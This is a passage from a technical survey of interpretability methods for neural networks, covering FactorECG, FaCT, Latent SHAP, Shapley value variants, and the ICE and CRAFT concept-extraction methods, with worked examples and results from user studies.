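| Linear model, factors | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Replacing the small neural network with a linear model reduced accuracy the most on all three tasks. Compressing the beat reduced it less, and using one beat instead of the full recording lowered accuracy mainly for predicting death. Patlatzoglou and colleagues also tried a model that can redraw the typical heartbeat for a given age or sex, but its accuracy was even lower.

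They dispute earlier findings that autoencoder factors can match ordinary networks. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. Van de Leur and colleagues used boosted trees for their two harder tasks, which avoids the loss in performance from using a linear model. Their logistic regressions predicted conventional diagnoses, and doctors define many of these by features of the beat that a single factor captures.

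More factors improved accuracy but also gave people more to interpret. When Patlatzoglou and colleagues used 51 factors in the autoencoder instead of 18, the linear model's error in predicting age fell from 10.85 to 10.07 years. Even the best autoencoder discarded small, rapid fluctuations. Some of these come from muscle activity rather than the heart, so a network that uses them may be relying on a coincidence in its training data.

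### Where FactorECG is exact

For a diagnosis, FactorECG's last step is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + \sum_k b_k z_k ,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability, $z_k$ is the patient's value for factor $k$ and $b_k$ is its weight. All the factors are zero for the average heartbeat, so $b_k z_k$ is exactly what factor $k$ adds relative to that heartbeat. If a factor has a weight of 0.8 and a patient's value is 2.5, it adds 2 to the left-hand side and multiplies the odds of the diagnosis by about 7.4. No second model has to imitate the first.

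The boosted trees have no such formula, and their Shapley values still depend on how the analyst fills in absent factors.

The encoder is a convolutional neural network and remains a black box. An explanation can start from "factor 5 is high", but does not show which voltages made that factor high. SHAPCA's classifiers also take components as input, but their encoder is a weighted sum whose weights anyone can inspect.

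The decoder produces the drawings of a factor, whereas the prediction uses the encoder. Training makes the two consistent for common heartbeats, but the encoder can give an unusual beat a factor value whose drawing looks little like the patient's ECG. Each drawing also starts from the average heartbeat, and because the decoder is nonlinear, the same change in a factor may look different in a patient whose other factors are far from zero. Training pushes the factors towards a standard deviation of 1, so values of −5 and 5 are extreme, and the drawings probably exaggerate what a factor does in most patients.

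The names are approximate as well. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two quantities have in common. Factor 10 shares 92% of its variance with heart rate, so "heart rate" is a good name. Factor 25 correlates more strongly with QRS duration than any other factor does, but the correlation is only −0.47, so the two share just 22% of their variance. A cardiologist who read the factor as "QRS duration" would miss most of what it measures. Some factors may have no familiar name. *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes* uses an autoencoder partly because an ECG may contain informative shapes that standard measurements miss or that people cannot see.

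Van de Leur and colleagues did not test whether clinicians understood the explanations. Their preprint calls the method "fully explainable". The journal version, *Improving explainability of deep neural network-based electrocardiogram interpretation using variational auto-encoders* (2022), claims only an improvement over heatmaps and links most, but not all, of the factors to physiological processes. It would be useful to train the same boosted trees on heart rate, QRS duration and other standard measurements, which cardiologists already understand, and compare the results. If accuracy were similar, there would be little reason to interpret new factors.

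In *Explainable ECG analysis by explicit information disentanglement with VAEs*, Van der Valk, Atsma and colleagues (2025) reduce the amount to interpret in another way, by dividing the factors into a set that carries information about the diagnosis and a set for everything else.

### FactorECG in other patients

Later studies applied the factors to cardiac resynchronisation therapy, in which a pacemaker makes the two ventricles contract together. Many patients who qualify under current guidelines do not benefit. In *Electrocardiogram-based deep learning improves outcome prediction following cardiac resynchronization therapy*, Wouters, van de Leur and colleagues found that FactorECG predicted death, a heart transplant or the implantation of a heart pump better than the guideline criteria did. According to a review, *Quest for the ideal assessment of electrical ventricular dyssynchrony*, FactorECG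 had a C-statistic (on the same scale as AUROC) of 0.69 in these 1,306 patients, compared with 0.57 for the guideline criteria and 0.61 for the area of the QRS complex.

*External validation of an explainable electrocardiogram-only deep learning algorithm* (2026) tested how well the Dutch model predicted which of 161 patients from the University of Virginia had hearts that would not respond to the therapy, as judged by the change in heart volume. The model scored 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.76). The American criteria for left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that doctors use to select patients, scored 0.51, about the same as guessing.

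Refitting the model raised its score to 0.74, and adding measurements of how the heart moves raised it to 0.79. These scores suggest that the factors are still informative at a new hospital, but they are weaker evidence that the original weights transfer there. Neither study asked doctors to interpret a factor, so the accuracy results are much better established than the factors' names.

### Tracing contributions back to the pixels

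In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) build an image classifier without an opaque encoder like FactorECG's. They design every step from the pixels to the prediction so that they can divide its output exactly among its inputs.

They use an existing type of network layer called B-cos. For an input $x$ and a weight vector $\hat w$ of length 1, one unit of the layer computes

$$f(x) = (\hat w \cdot x)\,\bigl|\cos(\hat w, x)\bigr|^{B-1}.$$

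The cosine measures how well the input lines up with the weights, and a larger $B$ reduces the output more when they are poorly aligned. For any particular input, the cosine is a fixed number, so the unit's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. A stack of these layers also computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $f(x) = \tilde W(x)\,x$. The layers add no constants, because a constant would contribute to the output without coming from any input.

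For $\hat w = (0.6, 0.8)$, $B = 2$ and the input (3, 4), the input points in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. The first component contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second contributes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

These contributions add up exactly to the output, but they do not measure how much the output would change if an input were missing. Setting the second input to zero also lowers the cosine to 0.6, so the output becomes 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08. It falls by 3.92, more than the second input's contribution of 3.2, because the weights in $\tilde W(x)$ depend on the input.

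A sparse autoencoder in the middle of FaCT's network rewrites the activations at each image location as a combination of a few concepts. Most versions use 16 or 32 concepts per location, out of 8,192 or 16,384. The remaining layers receive only the reconstructed activations, so the prediction depends only on the concepts. The autoencoder has no constants either, so the score for a class is the sum of its concept contributions, and the activation of a concept is the sum of its pixel contributions. For one photograph of a school bus, a concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" score.

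All classes share the same concepts, which helps explain mistakes. When FaCT classified a basketball photograph as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the scores for both sports.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by using them to rank concepts by importance, then deleting the concepts in that order. The class score fell faster than when they ranked the concepts with two earlier measures. In the earlier layers, much of the fall came from a few concepts that were active in every image and probably represent average activations. Such concepts reveal little about a particular photograph, even if their contributions are large. The contributions still gave the best ranking when the researchers protected these concepts from deletion.

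The sparse autoencoder lowered accuracy by less than 3% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and by less than 1% on a dataset of birds. Both comparisons are with B-cos networks, so they leave out any accuracy lost by using B-cos layers.

For the user study, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues picked 200 FaCT concepts at random, half from an early layer and half from a late one, along with 60 individual channels from an ordinary B-cos network. Participants saw the ten images that activated each concept or channel most strongly and rated how interpretable it was from 1 to 5. Across 38 complete responses, participants rated the FaCT concepts far more interpretable than the channels in both layers.

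The study also tested whether highlighting the pixels behind each concept helped. One group of participants saw a concept with highlighting and another saw it without. Highlighting raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. A concept for upward-facing curves gained 2.5 points, since few people can guess from ten whole photographs that they have these curves in common.

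The average gain is probably too high. The analysis covers concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting, and only about four people rated each version. Some of those scores must have been low by chance and would have been higher with another group of raters, even without highlighting. In addition, participants rated how interpretable the concepts seemed but did not have to predict what the classifier would do.

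FaCT's arithmetic is exact, but it does not name the concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues labelled those in the basketball photograph with an automatic tool, keeping the best of its top three suggestions for each concept. "Balls" and "jerseys" fit well, but the tool labelled the limbs "flexible". Participants gave some concepts low ratings even with highlighting. It is not known whether a network without such concepts could be as accurate.

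## Translating into named attributes without a way back: Latent SHAP

Someone has to look at FaCT's concepts and find names for them. Latent SHAP, by Bitton and colleagues, starts with named attributes, such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings", and uses them to explain a classifier that takes pixels as input.

Let $h$ be a function, such as a second neural network, that computes the attributes from a photograph. $h$ has no inverse, and Bitton and colleagues point out that the same is true of most functions that summarise or abstract. For instance, you can't recover a customer's individual purchases from their average spending.

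Shapley values require the model's output for combinations of attributes that may not appear in any photograph in the data. De Mijolla and colleagues could turn such combinations into images, but Latent SHAP has no decoder, so it can't do this.

### Estimating outputs from similar examples

Latent SHAP estimates the missing outputs from examples with similar attributes. To explain the classifier's output for a photograph $x$, the analyst

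1. picks a random background set of photographs and uses $h$ to find the attributes of each;
2. makes many hybrids of $x$ and the background photographs, taking some pixels from one and the rest from the other;
3. runs both $h$ and the classifier $f$ on every hybrid, which produces a library of attribute lists with known outputs;
4. makes the attribute lists for the Shapley calculation by combining some of the attributes of $x$ with the remaining attributes of each background photograph;
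5. estimates the classifier's output for each of these lists from the library;
6. averages the estimates for each set of attributes to get its payoff, and fits a weighted linear model to the payoffs, as SHAP does. The coefficients are the attributions.

The fifth step replaces the decoder. It measures the proximity of two attribute lists, $u$ and $v$, by

$$\pi(u, v) = e^{-D(u,v)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $D$ is the distance between them and $\sigma$ sets how quickly proximity falls with distance. The estimate for a list $z$ is a weighted average of the outputs for the library images $x_i$:

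$$\hat f(z) = \sum_i w_i\, f(x_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\pi(z,\,h(x_i))}}{\sum_j e^{\pi(z,\,h(x_j))}} .$$

The formula for the weights is called a softmax. It makes them positive and makes them sum to 1.

Suppose there are only two attributes, smiling and earrings, and the analyst needs the output for someone who smiles and wears no earrings, $z = (1, 0)$. The library has four entries, and $\sigma = 1$.

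| Entry | Smiling | Earrings | Output | Squared distance from $z$ | Proximity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.980 | 0.398 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.216 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.216 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.171 |

The estimate is 0.398 × 0.8 + 0.216 × 0.9 + 0.216 × 0.3 + 0.171 × 0.2, or about 0.61. This is closer to 0.55, the plain average of the four outputs, than to 0.8, the output of entry A, even though entry A matches the list almost perfectly.

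The softmax causes this because proximity is between 0 and 1, so the closest entry can have at most $e$, or about 2.7, times the weight of the most distant one. Making $\sigma$ smaller doesn't help. In a library of hundreds of entries, most of them far from $z$, the estimate will stay near the overall average. If the software follows the printed formula, all the payoffs will therefore be too similar and the attributions too small. The attributions may still have roughly the right sizes relative to one another, but they will add up to the difference between two estimates, which can be much smaller than the difference between the classifier's actual outputs. Weighting the entries in proportion to their proximity would give 0.68 in the example, and the result would approach 0.8 with a smaller $\sigma$.

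The library also contains unrealistic images. Latent SHAP doesn't need a face editor like STGAN, but it runs both networks on photographs patched together from two people. These hybrids probably help by supplying many entries that resemble $x$. However, neither network was trained on such pictures, and a mistake by either one goes into the library as if it were correct.

### A test with a known answer

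Bitton and colleagues first tested the method on a problem where an inverse exists, so that they could calculate the right answer. They drew 1,000 examples with eight features from a multivariate normal distribution. An example belongs to class 1 if its first four features add up to more than its last four, and to class 0 otherwise. A logistic regression trained on half of the examples classified 98.2% of the other half correctly.

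Bitton and colleagues used PCA as $h$, so the explanatory features were the eight principal components. They kept all eight so that PCA could be inverted, which let ordinary SHAP decode each combination of components and run the classifier on it. They treated the resulting explanation as the ground truth. Latent SHAP then explained the same predictions without the inverse. With 200 background samples, the mean cosine similarity between the two explanations was 0.93 over 500 test examples.

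They then added random noise to the components to imitate an $h$ that makes mistakes. With noise of up to 15% of each component's standard deviation and more than 100 background samples, mean similarity was between 0.78 and 0.90. It fell further as the noise increased, but more slowly with larger background sets.

These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than explaining faces. PCA with all its components only rotates the data, so examples with similar components also have similar original features and usually similar outputs. Two photographs with identical attributes, however, can look very different, and the classifier may treat them differently. Adding noise makes the components less accurate, but it does not reproduce cases where the attributes are correct and the classifier relies on something they leave out.

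Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of an explanation. Latent SHAP would get the same score if all its values were ten times too small, so the test could not detect the shrinkage caused by the softmax.

### Why translating the attributions fails

Bitton and colleagues used a baseline that seems easier, which was to compute SHAP values for the original features and put those values through $h$ as if they were an input. Its explanations were very far from the correct ones.

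The earlier example $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ shows why. At the input (2, 2), the original features contribute 6 and 2, while the level and difference components contribute 8 and 0. The shortcut applies the PCA formulas to the contributions and gets

$$\frac{6 + 2}{\sqrt 2} \approx 5.66, \qquad \frac{6 - 2}{\sqrt 2} \approx 2.83 .$$

It gives the difference component credit for a difference of zero, and the total is 8.49 instead of 8.

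In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its coefficient $\beta_j$ times its distance from the average, $x_j - \mu_j$. The correct contribution of component $k$, with loadings $a_{jk}$, is the component's coefficient times its score:

$$\Bigl(\sum_j a_{jk}\beta_j\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_j a_{jk}(x_j - \mu_j)\Bigr).$$

The shortcut calculates $\sum_j a_{jk}\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$ instead. PCA's loadings are weights for combining measurements, but the shortcut applies them to contributions, which are measurements already multiplied by coefficients. With faces, this would mean running a smile detector on a heatmap, which makes no sense. SHAPCA's back-projection makes a similar mistake in the opposite direction.

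### Named attributes for the "attractive" label

For the face experiment, Bitton and colleagues trained a convolutional network to predict the "attractive" label in CelebA, the dataset of celebrity photographs that de Mijolla and colleagues also used. The network had an F1 score of 78.5%. This score combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. A second network of similar design served as $h$ and predicted the other 39 attributes, with an F1 score of 82.7%.

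In the explanations for individual faces, most attributes had little or no influence. Many attributes usually had small negative values when the classifier judged a face unattractive, while a few had large positive values when it judged a face attractive.

The values depended on the size of the background set. For one face, "high cheekbones" had a value of −0.04 and was the seventh most important attribute with 50 background photographs, but it dropped out of the top nine with 150. The change is small, but it would alter a report that listed only the top nine.

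Bitton and colleagues had no correct explanations to compare these with, so they compared the values across many faces with the correlations between the attributes and the "attractive" label, and the two agreed. "Heavy makeup" correlates positively with the label in the data and raised the score in the explanations, while "male" correlates negatively with the label and lowered the score.

Almost any reasonably accurate classifier would pass this check. Its outputs follow the labels, and Latent SHAP relates those outputs to the attributes, so the result will resemble the correlations in the labels no matter which pixels the classifier uses. The check could reveal a serious error such as reversed signs, but it can't show that the classifier responds to makeup rather than to smooth skin, flattering light or anything else that often accompanies makeup in photographs of celebrities.

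A classifier for "mouth slightly open", which de Mijolla and colleagues used as a check, would be more informative, since the attribute of that name should get most of the credit. The share that went to "smiling" would be especially interesting, because people often open their mouths when they smile.

The attributes also come from a black box. If the second network recognises "heavy makeup" partly from smooth skin, the attribute in the explanation doesn't quite match its name.

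### Sprites, text and network security

The same group later published a journal version with more tests, *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations* (Malach, Meiseles and colleagues, 2025). They measured faithfulness on an artificial dataset and on dSprites, and demonstrated Latent SHAP in computer vision, language processing and cybersecurity. The models they explained included ensembles, deep neural networks and large language models.

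The dSprites images are much closer to the face problem than eight numbers are, because the classifier takes in pixels and the explanation uses properties such as scale and position. But they lack two of the main difficulties with faces. According to TensorFlow's description, the dataset's 737,280 images contain every combination of the factors exactly once, so no factor is correlated with any other. The factors also determine the whole image, so a classifier has nothing else to use. A good result on dSprites therefore doesn't show how Latent SHAP divides credit among attributes that usually occur together, or what it does when the classifier relies on something outside the list of attributes.

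Latent SHAP has the clearest practical advantage in the language and cybersecurity examples, where no inverse exists. It needs only the model's outputs, while many concept-based explanation methods need access to the internal activations. But without an inverse, these examples also lack a decoder that could supply the right answer. Abstract attributes also don't suit every reader, as Zytek and colleagues found with security analysts.

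### Credit for a feature the model does not use

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a feature that a model ignores should get credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses. The answer depends on how the payoff treats missing features. The interventional method fills them in with values from any examples in the data, and the observational method uses only examples that match the features still present:

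$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] .$$

The symbol $do$ means that the analyst sets the features in $S$ to their values without changing the distribution of the others.

For example, the model $f = x_1$ ignores a second feature, $x_2$. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. At the input (1, 1), the interventional method gives $x_1$ the whole output of 1 and gives $x_2$ nothing. In the observational method, learning first that $x_2$ is 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9, because $x_1$ is then probably high too. Learning $x_2$ after $x_1$ adds nothing. Averaging over these two orders gives 0.45 to $x_2$ and leaves 0.55 for $x_1$.

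Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with the observational formula and used the interventional one as an approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the interventional formula is conceptually right and that later attempts to improve the approximation were mistaken.

The objection to the interventional method is that filling in values freely creates impossible inputs. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland raised this objection for risk management, arguing that the model's behaviour on such inputs can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular tool for explaining tree models, still use the interventional method by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

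Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that interventional and observational Shapley values are each right for some purposes. They trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index, which was not an input, had no importance under the interventional values but some under the observational values, because it is correlated with the inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that observational values could help detect bias, since a model may still depend on a sensitive feature through other features after its developers have removed it.

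Two more experiments illustrate the choice. The first used a model that predicts whether people will default on a loan. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, so they recommend this method for an applicant who wants to know what to change. The result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional ranking puts first the features that move the output most when changed to their averages. Also, a real applicant can't always change one feature without changing others.

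The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, because it also assigned importance to genes that the lasso had dropped. But interventional values did about as well when the model was an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours.

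A feature that has no effect on the interventional payoff in any combination gets a value of zero. But a feature with a value of zero may still have an effect, because positive and negative effects can cancel out, as *Null importance* (2026) notes. People may nevertheless find the simpler logic easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a version that treats every missing feature as independent, though these ratings don't show that they understood the model better. That version also makes impossible inputs more common.

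### What this means for "smiling" and "earrings"

The dispute takes a different form with named attributes, because they are not inputs to the classifier. To find out whether the classifier uses earrings, someone would have to add or remove them in the photograph without changing anything else. That requires an image editor, which carries the same risk of hidden traces discussed earlier for STGAN.

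Latent SHAP does something in between. It combines attributes freely, as the interventional method does, but it estimates the outputs from images with similar attributes, so whatever usually accompanies an attribute affects its value. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for photographs taken in studio light and 0 for all others, and lighting is not on the list. In the library, 80% of the people with earrings are in studio light, compared with 30% of those without. Even with perfect estimates of the average output, lists with earrings would get 0.8 and lists without them 0.3. If half of the background photographs show earrings and no other attribute is related to the lighting, the payoff before earrings are fixed is 0.55, the average of the two. Fixing them raises it to 0.8, so Latent SHAP would credit a person's earrings with 0.25, although painting them out of the picture would not change the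 classifier's output.

Credit can also spread between attributes that are both on the list. Suppose the classifier responds only to smiling, and the people in the library who smile are exactly those who wear earrings. A list with only a smile and a list with only earrings are each equally close to both groups, so the two lists get the same estimate. The Shapley rule then divides the credit equally between smiling and earrings. A larger background set would separate the two attributes only if it included people with one and not the other.

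An auditor can use values like these to check whether the classifier gives women higher scores, for whatever reason, although comparing the average scores of men and women would be simpler. The values are much less useful to someone deciding what to change in a photograph, or to a developer looking for the cause of an error.

Chen and colleagues suggest making the two methods agree by rewriting the model in terms of independent factors. This is hard with named attributes, because makeup, earrings and gender are correlated in CelebA, and removing the correlations would produce quantities that no longer match the attributes' names.

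It is easier to check whether the list leaves out something important. The analyst can group photographs that have the same attributes and see how much the classifier's output varies within each group. In the studio-light example, 80% of the people with earrings would get an output of 1 and the rest 0, so the list must be missing something the classifier uses. Bitton and colleagues did not report this variation in their 2022 face experiment.

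## Factorising an image network's activations into visual concepts

A list of attributes chosen in advance, like the one in Latent SHAP, can leave out something the classifier uses. Another approach takes the explanatory features from the network's own activations and names them afterwards. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called ICE. It compares three ways of choosing the features, measuring how faithful each is to the network and how well people can recognise the results.

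### Rebuilding a layer from a few directions

ICE splits a trained network at one layer, $f(x) = h(g(x))$. For each image, $g$ produces a grid of positions with a list of activations at each one. In the last such layer of ResNet50, the grid has 7 by 7 positions and each list has 2,048 numbers, called channels. ICE takes many images of one class and stacks all their lists into a matrix $V$, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. It then factorises the matrix:

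$$V = SP + U .$$

Each row of $P$ is a concept direction. Each row of $S$ gives the amount of every concept at one position, and $U$ is what the concepts don't capture. For the rebuilding test, the analyst runs $h$ on $SP$ instead of $V$.

After this last grid, many networks only average the activations over all positions, multiply them by a list of weights $w$ for each class, and add a constant $b$. The class score is then

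$$\bar S P w + \bar U w + b ,$$

where the bars stand for averages over positions. A concept's contribution is its average amount times its entry in $Pw$. These contributions are exact apart from the leftover term $\bar U w$, and a concept has the same weight in every image. If the analyst splits the network earlier, $h$ is no longer linear, and ICE has to estimate the weights from average gradients.

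To show people a concept, ICE displays the images with the highest scores for it and highlights the regions where it is strongest.

### What each method allows

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the three methods all fit $SP$ to $V$ but put different limits on $S$ and $P$. PCA requires the directions in $P$ to be perpendicular. K-means clustering allows only one concept at each position, so every row of $S$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in $S$ or $P$. Sparse autoencoders fit the same scheme, with a cap on the number of non-zero scores.

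Suppose a layer has only three channels, and the rows of $V$ come from a patch showing an ear, a patch of fur, and a patch with both. NMF with two concepts gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The first concept is "ear", the second is "fur", and the third patch contains one unit of each.

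PCA first subtracts the average row, (4/3, 4/3, 4/3). The first direction it finds is $(1, 0, -1)/\sqrt 2$. The ear patch scores $\sqrt 2$ on this direction, the fur patch scores $-\sqrt 2$, and the patch containing both ear and fur scores 0. The second direction, $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt 3$, measures total activity. These two directions also rebuild the matrix exactly, but neither represents ear or fur alone. Someone who saw only the top-scoring patches for the first direction would call it "ear" and miss that fur lowers the score.

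Clustering has to treat the third patch as either ear or fur. If it groups the patch with the ear, it represents both as (2, 1.5, 1). The table shows the total squared error for each method.

| Method | One direction | Two directions |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 2 | 0 |
| NMF | 4 | 0 |
| Clustering | 6 | 2.5 |

PCA wins with one direction only because it also has the average row to work with.

NMF suits these networks because most of them set negative activations to zero, so $V$ has no negative entries. A PCA reconstruction can contain negative values, which the network would never produce. But NMF may have more than one solution. If ears and fur each produced a little activity in all three channels, other pairs of non-negative directions would reconstruct the matrix equally well.

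Fel and colleagues compared the methods on the penultimate layers of EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, using 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the range across the three networks. The last column shows how much the concepts change when the method uses a different subset of the images.

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of scores equal to zero | Instability |
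|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54–0.73 | 0 | 0.38–0.43 |
| NMF | 0.57–0.75 | 0.44–0.68 | 0.14–0.17 |
| Clustering | 0.66–0.84 | 0.95 | 0.04–0.08 |

NMF's error was only 0.02 or 0.03 higher than PCA's in each network, and its concepts were much more stable. However, all the errors were large; even PCA's was more than half the size of the activations.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the same comparison, adds that PCA can miss a concept that hardly varies, such as the head in photographs of dogs. It concludes that NMF is a compromise between the other two methods. The claim that NMF's concepts are easier to understand than PCA's depends on experiments with people, like the one for ICE.

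### Faithful directions that people could not recognise

Zhang and colleagues measured faithfulness on two versions of ResNet50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 200 species of bird. They extracted between 5 and 50 concepts for every class, in steps of five, and compared the network's predictions before and after rebuilding the activations. One measure was the share of images whose predicted class stayed the same, counting only the top five classes as candidates. The other was the relative error in the score of the correct class:

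$$\frac{\sum_i |f(x_i) - \hat f(x_i)|}{\sum_i |f(x_i)|} ,$$

where $\hat f$ is the network running on rebuilt activations.

PCA was the most faithful on both measures. NMF was close behind, though the gap widened as the number of concepts grew, and clustering was clearly the worst. All three improved with more concepts. Zhang and colleagues also suggest using the rebuilt network itself to make predictions. With at least 30 concepts from PCA or NMF, its accuracy would be 2–5% lower, but the explanation would match the model exactly. FactorECG also accepts lower accuracy in return for an explanation that matches the model exactly.

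For the human experiment, they recruited 157 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one of nine groups, covering three methods and three combinations of network and data. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the matching row from five rows of example images, each illustrating a different concept from the same class. They also described each concept in one or two words. After five practice images, they did 15 test images and rated the explanations. The table shows the percentage of correct matches, which would be 20% by guessing.

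| Network and data | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 |

NMF beat PCA in all three cases (p < 0.001), but it was significantly better than clustering only for Inception-V3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that PCA is less suitable for explanations because its directions, though more faithful, lack interpretability. They consider clustering interpretable but less faithful, and they recommend NMF.

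They attribute PCA's poor result to much the same problem as in the ear-and-fur example, where part of each direction points to negative values, which have no clear meaning in these networks. The display may have made this worse because it illustrated each concept only with its highest-scoring images. Showing both ends of a PCA direction would have been a fairer test.

Participants did not notice the difference on ImageNet. With ResNet50, the PCA group was right 37.8% of the time but reported 78.3% confidence, slightly more than the NMF group. Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the methods either, so asking people whether they understood an explanation would not have revealed the main finding. The one- or two-word descriptions agreed significantly more for NMF than for PCA, but only on the bird images.

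Participants in the study saw the five most heavily weighted of ten concepts, whereas the faithfulness tests used up to 50. The explanations were more faithful with more concepts, but the experiment does not show whether people could still tell the concepts apart at those larger numbers.

The matching task also tests only whether a concept looks coherent. A person can match ears to ears without knowing how the network uses them. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, called tasks like this an oversimplification and gave people a harder one. They created pictures of two kinds of abstract animal, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in leg position. They also made the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks partly predictive of the class, and trained a network on the pictures. Participants had to say whether each of five attributes, such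 as colour or background, was relevant to the network.

One group saw concepts in the style of ICE, with highlighted regions, and another saw a simple grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's output. The grid group was correct 80.8% of the time and the concept group 32.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Only 18.6% of the concept group recognised that the background was irrelevant. One participant complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Highlighting a region cannot separate colour from shape, because both occupy the same pixels.

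This is weaker evidence against ICE than it appears. Because the network had negative activations, Sixt and colleagues used an ordinary factorisation without the non-negativity constraint that ICE depends on. The concepts they showed were also only weakly correlated with the network's output, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.34. But NMF would still have the problem of overlapping attributes, which affects faces as well as abstract animals.

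### Splitting concepts and scoring their importance

CRAFT, the method that explained the astronaut classified as a shovel, also uses NMF. Fel and colleagues collect the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies, so the concepts can reveal the causes of mistakes. They cut the images into crops and average the activations over each crop before factorising, so each row of $V$ describes a crop rather than a single position. They used 25 concepts per class.

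CRAFT's first addition is recursion. A network's later layers merge features that belong to the same class, so a concept found there may mix several things. If a concept for "parachute" is hard to understand, the analyst takes the 10% of crops that score highest on it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer into sub-concepts.

The second is a way of ranking concepts. ICE uses gradients, which describe the effect of a very small change and are noisy in deep networks. CRAFT instead multiplies the concept amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, written $M_1, \dots, M_r$, rebuilds the activations and records the output $Y$. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index,

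$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} ,$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the random numbers except $M_i$. The index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if every other concept were fixed. It includes the concept's interactions with the others.

If the output is $3M_1 + M_2$, the indices are 9/10 and 1/10, because variance depends on the square of each coefficient. The output $3M_1 - M_2$ gives the same indices, so one cannot tell from a Sobol score whether a concept supports the class or counts against it.

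Fel and colleagues checked the ranking with deletion and insertion tests in which they removed or restored concepts instead of pixels. To remove a concept, they set its amount to zero, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the network. On more than 100,000 images, the class score changed faster when they followed the Sobol ranking than the gradient-based one.

In the later comparison of extraction methods, Fel and colleagues proved that four other importance measures give the best possible deletion and insertion scores at the penultimate layer. The class score there is a sum of concept contributions, so the best strategy is to remove concepts in order of contribution. One of the four, Gradient × Input, multiplies each concept's amount by its gradient, which at this layer gives exactly its contribution. Sobol indices are not among the four because they are based on squared effects, so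 a concept can rank highly even when it lowers the score.

These measures also work for single images. For the class "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in about 90% of the images. This texture also led the network to classify an orange as a lemon, and a concept for wedge shapes led it to classify a cathedral roof as one. When the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

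CRAFT's third addition is a heatmap for each concept, which shows where in a new image the concept appears. The concept amounts come from an optimisation rather than a formula, which makes their gradients harder to compute. Fel and colleagues obtain the gradients from the conditions that the solution must satisfy, without tracing every step of the optimisation.

### Predicting the network with CRAFT's help

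The main user study for CRAFT was more demanding than ICE's matching task. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's prediction and an explanation, then predicted the network's output for seven new images without an explanation. Fel and colleagues divided the participants' average accuracy by that of people who had trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means that the explanations helped.

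| Task | CRAFT | Concepts without heatmaps | ACE | Best heatmap method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
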